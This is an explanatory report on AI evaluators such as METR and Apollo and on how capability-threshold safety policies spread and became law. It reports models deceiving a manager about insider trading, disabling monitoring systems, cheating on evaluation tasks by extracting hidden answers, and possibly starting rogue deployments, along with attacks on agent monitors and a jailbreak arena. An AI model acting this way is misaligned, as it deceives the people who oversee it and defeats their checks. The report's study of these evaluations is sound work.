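ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC. It then published a proposal for capability-threshold policies, and took the name METR that December.

Marius Hobbhahn and several colleagues founded Apollo Research in London in May 2023. Apollo focused on deception, particularly whether a model might appear to cooperate while pursuing another goal. That November it demonstrated GPT-4 playing a stock trader under pressure to make money. The model traded on an inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. In December 2024 Apollo reported that five of six leading models schemed in at least one of its tests, for example by disabling a monitoring system that would have interfered with their assigned goal. OpenAI had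 brought Apollo in to test one of the five, o1, before its release.

Companies had good reasons to invite these groups in. A developer's claim that its own model is safe is not very convincing, and in 2023 few outsiders had the skills to check it. Governments lacked the skills too. METR answered five US government requests for comment between June 2023 and March 2025, according to its *Updates*, and one of its hiring posts listed "major world governments" among its partners.

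Evaluation also gave donors something tangible to pay for, because a funder can read a test report but can't easily tell whether a theory of alignment is progressing. In 2024 the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, backed a joint programme of METR and the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations*. In August 2026 METR announced it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

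### Testers need permission

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale, but an evaluator needs the company's permission to test one before release or to find out what the company does with it internally. A company that dislikes the results can decline to invite the evaluator back.

METR was unusually frank about the terms of its June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

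In return, METR got more access than it had in 2023. OpenAI let it read the model's private reasoning and gave it a version without the usual safeguards. METR had also come to doubt that testing a model shortly before release was enough, however good the access. In January 2025, it published an article arguing that models can be dangerous before their public release, for instance if someone steals one or a company uses it carelessly for its own work.

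METR has since gained more access to the companies' internal information and systems. In October 2025 it published its first review of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. For a later review of the Claude Opus 4.6 risk report, METR received a copy without the public version's redactions (METR 2026). A METR employee then spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

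For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main conclusion, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Anthropic went furthest in opening up to outside evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give them continuous access like that of an employee, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that there were six of them, with company laptops and desks. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence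 also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The terms are better than those OpenAI set in June. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic does not pay METR for the work. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At that point OpenAI had announced no similar plan, although Altman had praised the idea.

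Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had rejected this comparison a month earlier. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's people are too close to the company. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. ARC Evals was already in the same building in 2022. Gyges wrote that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that accountants must meet.

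Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The personal ties are harder to weigh, because the people who understand these systems best have mostly worked at the companies or alongside people who do. Benton is a better evaluator because he knows Anthropic, though his friendships there may also make him more lenient.

METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, which counts against the idea that it stays quiet in exchange for access. The better argument for Gyges's side is that outsiders cannot see the questions METR never got to ask.

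The field has no common auditing standard. Anthropic now lists what it expects of evaluators, including expertise in frontier models and independence, meaning that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. These requirements are sensible, but the company being evaluated wrote them and decides who meets them. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

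### Measuring the length of tasks

METR is now best known for a graph. In March 2025 it published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which expressed a model's ability as a length of time. The method works as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. AI models attempt the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time a person needs. If t is the human time, the chance is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
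4. The value of h is the model's "50% time horizon," the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, it has a 20% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. It is often misread as how long the model works unattended.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months over that period and has grown faster since. In June 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

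METR did not trust its estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate treats each detected cheat as a failure. Counting the cheats as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours with a very large margin of error. The tasks were also becoming too easy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged in January that few of them were too hard for the newest models.

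The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that in one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful.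 The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Did the purpose change?

ARC Evals originally tested whether models could self-replicate, and a company whose model passed was supposed to add safeguards or stop. A time horizon of 11 hours does not require anyone to act. Governments, journalists and researchers can use the measurement to see how quickly AI is improving, and METR's graph of it has probably reached more people than any test result tied to a company's policy.

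When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, AI safety researchers argued online about whether years of work on evaluations had been worthwhile. A METR staff member described the organization's purpose as keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. The staff member said METR would keep asking how dangerous current and near-future systems are, stay "boring and neutral," and try to explain instead of persuade. If political will increased later, an independent group of experts could help direct it. The staff member thought this purpose had stayed broadly the same since METR began, but said they might once have emphasized conditional commitments more.

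Others disagreed. One participant thought that METR and Apollo had both moved substantially away from the strategy of supplying tests for companies' commitments at least a year before. Another was glad of METR's work but was no longer sure how it was supposed to make the world safer.

The 2022 hiring notice supports the staff member on the main point. The original goals included understanding the danger and estimating how far off it was, and METR still pursues both. But commitments were prominent in the notice and central to Barnes's talk a few months later, so the change of emphasis was larger than "broadly constant" suggests. ARC Evals once said on its website that it might offer certification, but this never became a major part of METR's work. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now presents its model evaluations partly as a way "to pilot third-party evaluator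 arrangements."

Apollo also went from looking for scheming in models to helping a developer reduce it. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, which cut the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across their tests.

### Specialists and businesses

Newer evaluators cover narrower subjects or have paying customers. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a surprising choice for an independent evaluator because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. METR has no comparable commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

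Gray Swan, a startup founded in 2024, sells security testing for AI. It also runs a public arena where people compete for prizes by getting models to break their own rules, and it ranks the models by how well they resist. The ranking helps companies choose a model and advertises Gray Swan's services. It can also embarrass a developer, whose cooperation isn't necessary if the model is already on the market.

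Barnes had hoped for something like this variety. In her 2023 talk she said she wanted to help build "an ecosystem of a lot of different groups" that would test for different dangers. Because she said this before Apollo existed, the talk is better evidence of planning than any later recollection. But she had no way to bring these groups about. ARC Evals neither founded nor funded Apollo, and Gray Swan and Accenture saw a business opportunity. Her team's example and published methods probably helped, but much of the demand came from public alarm after ChatGPT.

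The growth of evaluation organizations was therefore deliberate at first and mostly emergent later, unless funders were coordinating it. Barnes had also wanted a standard that companies would sign and governments would then enforce. More evaluation organizations formed without such a standard, and developers still choose who tests their unreleased models and on what terms.

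## How capability-threshold policies spread from one company to twelve

The capability-threshold policy is the closest thing to the standard Barnes wanted. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, and eleven other companies followed within about eighteen months.

### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. It defined level 3 in some detail and promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

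A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially easier, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic began its work on misuse with biological weapons, for which the policy had four steps:

1. **Capability.** The model substantially increases the risk of a catastrophic attack, compared with what people can already learn from search engines and textbooks. Abilities that further training could bring out for under 1% of the original training cost also count, because someone who stole the model could do that training.
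2. **Test.** Anthropic looks for warning signs every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute grows fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power behind a model and gives credit for better training methods.
3. **Safeguards.** Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic needs security that terrorists and criminals are unlikely to beat and that even a state could beat only at significant expense. Before release, leading experts must spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help from the model, and fail.
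4. **Consequence.** If the security is not ready when a test gives a warning, Anthropic pauses training. If the experts succeed, it does not release the model.

Anthropic designed the tests to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. If a warning first appears at an effective compute of C, the danger should not begin until about 6C. In the worst case, a model shows no warning when tested just below C and is not tested again until almost 4C, which still leaves some room to keep training while staff run the tests. This only works if capabilities grow fairly smoothly and someone can identify where the danger begins.

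Nobody could yet say what would put a model over the threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic planned to work with biosecurity experts to determine who might attempt an attack, what help would matter to them, and what to measure. Its tests for self-replication, which it developed with ARC Evals, were much more specific. It listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple program that spreads to unprotected computers. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks put it over the threshold.

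The vagueness about biology mattered later. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either. It had put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 as a precaution.

### Where the idea came from

Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for its advice.

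ARC Evals published its own description a week later. The page, now METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, listed five things a developer should settle: which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards, what those safeguards were, how it would test its models, whether it was prepared to pause, and how others could check that it kept its commitments. ARC Evals thought this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI and to people who thought it too early to worry, since both could accept a pause that depended on test results. It credited Christiano with much of the content and Karnofsky with help on the framing.

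Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch capability-threshold policies. He gave three goals. A company that had publicly tied its next model to certain safeguards would work harder to get them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. Governments would find it easier to require practices that companies had already tried. Setting thresholds would also help people agree on what the dangers were. He said a substantial voluntary pause in AI development was not a core goal.

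He had reasons to remember it this way, since by then he worked at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president, and was defending a policy revision that dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally. But what ARC Evals wrote in 2023 partly supports him. It said that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. It reworded that passage in October 2023 after readers objected, before any second company had a policy. It also suggested an exception under which a developer whose rivals were racing ahead might continue if it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

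Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and otherwise promised to pause. Readers who took this as a promise to stop even if nobody else did were right. Karnofsky wrote that he wished the original had not given that impression so strongly.

Anthropic also wanted its rivals to follow. In 2026 it listed the "race to the top" among the policy's original aims and wrote that it had hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform laws. This is a recollection too, but Dario Amodei said much the same at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, before any rival had followed.

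In September 2023, ARC Evals thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong capability-threshold policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticize the policies, and regulators could eventually draw on the companies' experience. Most of this happened. ARC Evals had written down a plan for the whole field before the practice spread. It had no authority over the companies, but it could offer advice and draft wording, and it already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. It is harder to show that its efforts led to the later adoptions.

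### From a request to a deadline

The British government took up the idea next. Before the Bletchley summit, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed "responsible capability scaling" first among them. The wording is probably connected to ARC Evals' work on responsible scaling. ARC Evals had written in September that it was consulting several parties about the idea, and linked to a speech by Donelan as an example of the discussion.

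Anthropic replied by letter on 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*. On 27 October the government published links to the policies of seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company could answer without adopting thresholds, but it had to write something under that heading. OpenAI wrote that it was working on a "risk-informed development policy" and explained why it preferred that name to "responsible scaling policy." It published the result, now called the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023.

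Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before a second summit opened in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and how the company would stay below them. If safeguards could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all," as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Companies without a framework had to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

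The original signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Four more companies signed later: the chipmaker Nvidia, the American coding startup Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic published their frameworks in the summer of 2024. In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs, though xAI's was a draft. Counting Nvidia's, twelve companies had published frameworks by March. No new company joined them in the rest of the year.

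The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax, and Zhipu). Two others had published documents of a different kind. IBM had summarized its existing AI governance, and Samsung had a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection had lost its leaders and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, so it may have had little work left for a framework to cover.

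The gap seems to have lasted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) still listed the same six in a version revised after February 2026. Mistral has since signed a European code of practice that requires it to give regulators a framework, but it came last for safety in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

The adoptions after Seoul look largely like compulsion. They clustered around a deadline and stopped after it. All twelve companies that published policies had signed the commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed, published nothing. Even if the signatories would have published anyway, as three already had, that would not explain why six finished in the same month. The pressure was soft, because the British and South Korean governments could not punish companies for missing the deadline,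 and several missed it.

### What the texts share

The Seoul deadline explains when most of the companies published their policies, but it explains less about what they wrote. The commitments called for thresholds, safeguards and some form of accountability, so finding these in a policy is no evidence of copying. Details that the commitments did not call for are more useful evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe a catastrophe of similar size. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave the example of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's first framework, three months later, also put economic damage in the hundreds of billions, and its current one adds death or grave injury to thousands of people. Nothing about AI makes this the natural threshold, and xAI set a much lower one of a hundred deaths or a billion dollars.

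The testing schedules are stronger evidence of copying. Anthropic promised tests every three months and at each fourfold increase in effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework kept the three-month interval but raised the compute threshold to sixfold. Naver then promised to test every three months or when performance increases sixfold. Unlike a sixfold increase in compute, a sixfold increase in performance is hard to define. Naver probably took the number from DeepMind but left out the unit, effective compute.

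METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets passages from the policies side by side, which makes other borrowings visible. Microsoft's highest risk level for weapons includes helping an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat." OpenAI had used almost the same words for its own highest level since December 2023. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" resembles DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels."

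Other resemblances are weaker evidence. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's first framework did, but security engineers have long used the same four words to grade software flaws. Several policies distinguish between helping a novice make a known biological weapon and helping an expert invent a new one. Any biosecurity expert might suggest this distinction, and the companies may well have consulted some of the same experts.

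The companies also had many chances to exchange ideas. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which has published its own list of what a framework should contain. METR offers example drafts and advice to any developer that wants them. SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and her colleagues did their study, helped write G42's framework. Some of the shared wording may therefore come from common advisers rather than from one company reading another's policy.

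The policies spread in different ways at different times. Anthropic and ARC Evals both acted deliberately, since ARC Evals was promoting the idea and helped Anthropic carry it out. OpenAI and DeepMind had no deadline comparable to the one agreed in Seoul, and both knew of Anthropic's policy when they wrote their own, so the best explanation is that they imitated it. Most of the other companies needed a deadline before they wrote policies, and they then borrowed from existing ones.

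That sequence is closer to ARC Evals' plan than it would probably have been if no one had planned it. But ARC Evals had hoped companies would adopt strong policies and learn from using them before governments stepped in. Governments stepped in when only three companies had a policy, and the oldest policy was eight months old.

### How much the policies commit anyone to

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies. The most common elements tend to be the least burdensome for companies. All twelve policies describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and plans to update the policy. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and only seven say that the company will try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

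By METR's count, three of the twelve policies, those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, have no capability thresholds, so capability-threshold policies in the strict sense had spread to nine companies. Cohere's policy deals mainly with risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, and leaves out self-replication on the grounds that research on the danger is still immature. Nvidia rates risks by likelihood, severity and observability. These policies may be sensible for companies that mostly sell to other businesses.

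Stelling and colleagues examined the policies more closely, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving a supporting quotation and a reason for each score. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider." One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

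| Company | First published | Capability thresholds, according to METR | Conditions for halting development, according to METR | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | No | No | 10% |
| Magic | Summer 2024 | Yes | Yes | 11% |
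| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | 8% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | February 2025 | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | No | Yes | 16% |

The median score was 18%. The three companies that published before Seoul averaged 29%, compared with 16% for the nine that published afterwards. The later companies may have scored lower because they were mainly meeting a deadline, but the early three also had large safety teams and more time to revise.

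The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. It comes from industries that have managed risk for decades, and nobody yet knows how to do some of what it requires. The researchers judged only the written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. G42's third place deserves some caution because SaferAI helped write its policy, as the researchers disclosed.

The researchers' "peer ceiling" is a better measure of what the companies could have done. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The companies had evidently read one another's policies, but they mostly copied the outline and not the stricter provisions. The gap was widest in governance, where a company could have copied banks or its competitors. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for this kind of risk, and only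 G42 had a dedicated risk committee of managers.

No company's policy gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, which helps explain why METR had to accept OpenAI's terms in 2026. No company scored above 50% on pausing. xAI, one of four that scored 50%, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system."

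xAI's policy also shows how little a threshold can mean. Its February 2025 draft included specific capability limits. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability. The final policy, published in August, left the limits out. Google DeepMind also made its thresholds vaguer in 2025. It had defined one danger as AI speeding up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the new version referred only to "historical rates."

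Thresholds changed what Anthropic did. Karnofsky wrote that its models would not have become so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons without something very much like its policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He has a stake in the claim, but the safeguards exist, and Anthropic reported that some other companies had introduced similar ones. Such a policy can therefore affect a company's behaviour if the company takes it seriously, though publishing one is poor evidence that the company does.

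Several policies now also depend on what competitors do. Anthropic ruled this out in 2023 to avoid a race to the bottom, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. By 2025 its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar provisions, and Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

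Such clauses have a reasonable rationale, since one company's restraint may achieve little if a dangerous capability is already widely available. But when one company lowers its standards, the clauses also give the others grounds to lower theirs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raised a similar concern that other companies might use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

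## Which parts of threshold policies became law and which were withdrawn

A capability-threshold policy combines promises about publication, testing, safeguards, security against theft, and pausing if the safeguards are not ready. A company can keep some of these promises and drop others, and a legislature can make only some of them compulsory. By December 2026, governments had mostly made publication a legal duty, while companies had mostly backed away from promising to pause on their own or to have security good enough to stop a hostile state.

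### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It puts extra duties on models with "systemic risk," which by default means any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, or show compliance some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

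The safety and security chapter turns most of a threshold policy into a procedure:

1. The developer writes a framework and gives it to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The framework sorts risks into tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.
2. The developer tests the model for dangers in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In most cases outside evaluators must test it too.
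3. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has written itself and leaving a margin for error.
4. If the risks are acceptable, it may proceed. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again first, and keep the model off the market or withdraw it as necessary.
5. It sets a security goal that covers outside thieves, insiders and any other attackers it expects, and then meets that goal.
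6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model and tells it about serious incidents.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework describing its risk thresholds, tests, safeguards and security, and then follow it. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 itself does not set risk thresholds, specify safeguards or forbid any release.

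The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the prohibition with duties modelled on California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress could still override both states. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei called this hotly debated and argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

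### The bill California rejected

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Both bills dealt with catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but their requirements were very different.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
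| Written safety plan | Required before training, with a redacted copy for the public | Required, and public |
| Dangerous models | No use or release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
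| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller, specialized model could be just as dangerous. That cannot be his only reason for vetoing it, because he later signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. After the veto, he asked a group of academics for advice. In a report published in June 2025, they favoured transparency, and Wiener reshaped his new bill, SB 53, to match.

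The obvious explanation for why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not is that SB 53 required less of companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047. Publishing a framework had also become more common. Five companies had published one when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and twelve had when he signed SB 53, so requiring one would add little burden for most of the affected companies. The two bills had the same state, author and governor, but comparing them cannot show whether the lighter duties or the spread of frameworks mattered more.

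In New York, a single bill lost its prohibition on dangerous releases but kept its duty to publish, all within a few months. Governors in two states thus accepted a threshold policy's publication duty and refused its prohibition, which makes it slightly more likely that the duties themselves affected the outcome.

### Do regulators require what companies already do?

Karnofsky's generalization that regulators are more willing to require what companies already do is plausible, because the practice is already written down and the companies that follow it have less reason to fight the law.

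Anthropic counts two American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the EU Code among the successes of its threshold policy, since all three require developers to write frameworks for catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, who are more critical of the company, also describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

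The fourth step of the European procedure, Measure 4.2 of the Code, allows a developer to go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. When the Code came out in July 2025, no leading developer had publicly halted a model for crossing a threshold in the developer's own policy, so Europe seems to have required something that companies were not doing.

But the companies had promised to do it, in the Seoul commitments and in most of their own policies. Karnofsky's generalization still holds if it covers what companies have said they will do as well as what they do. This is a weaker claim than the original, because a promise can become a template for law before anyone knows whether it works.

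Measure 4.2 also lets the developer write the criteria for acceptable risk, so a company with lenient criteria might never have to stop. The AI Office can challenge the criteria, but by December 2026 the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months.

The measure has nevertheless outlasted one of the promises behind it. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, and in February 2026 it dropped its own promise to pause. It handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. It still must not proceed with models it sells in Europe if it judges the risks unacceptable, whatever its Responsible Scaling Policy allows.

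SB 53 also discourages developers from promising much in their published frameworks, because they can now face a penalty for breaking them. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that this is why it revised its policy eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. But any company's lawyers would notice the problem, and keeping legal duties and voluntary ambitions in separate documents is one way to avoid it.

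### What Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic began loosening its policy with modest changes to its testing requirements. In October 2024 it admitted to some lapses in the policy's first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also found that its methods could not predict capabilities precisely enough to guarantee the early warning it had promised.

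Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. According to GovAI, it also made three other significant cuts:

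- Anthropic had promised security that could stop a state from stealing its models once they became capable enough. It now recommends this to the whole industry and does not promise it alone.
- It used to specify safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. It now does so only for the next level.
- It had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it would publish a case explaining how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. It dropped both the threshold and the promise.

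The last of these cuts was awkwardly timed, because Anthropic removed the researcher threshold just as its models were getting close to it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult." It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, which is much of what the threshold would have required.

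Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also kept the executive responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for reporting violations and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its own procedures.

The main additions are about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models and explains its decision to continue. The report also covers models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these public goals instead of hard commitments, and grades itself on them. If a competitor introduces a more effective safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant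 effort to match it.

Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, with an exception for reckless competitors: Anthropic could lower its safeguards if its competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Some people conclude that little changed because the old policy already had an exception, but a company that does nothing is now left with weaker safeguards than under the old policy.

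### Hard targets and impossible ones

Anthropic judges that the policy improved its safeguards and influenced other companies and governments. It had also hoped that thresholds would produce agreement about the risks, but it found test results, such as those for biological weapons, too ambiguous. And it had expected governments to see the danger and help by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, but in its view the American federal government had done very little. The RAND research institute has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states, which it considers impossible to reach at present without help from national security agencies.

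Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought that committing to the level 3 safeguards had helped get them built because they were difficult but possible. He argued that when a company commits to something impossible, the staff who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold come under pressure to find that it has not, which distorts the company's judgement of risk. He preferred goals that a determined company could reach, along with an open statement of what would be necessary if everyone acted together.

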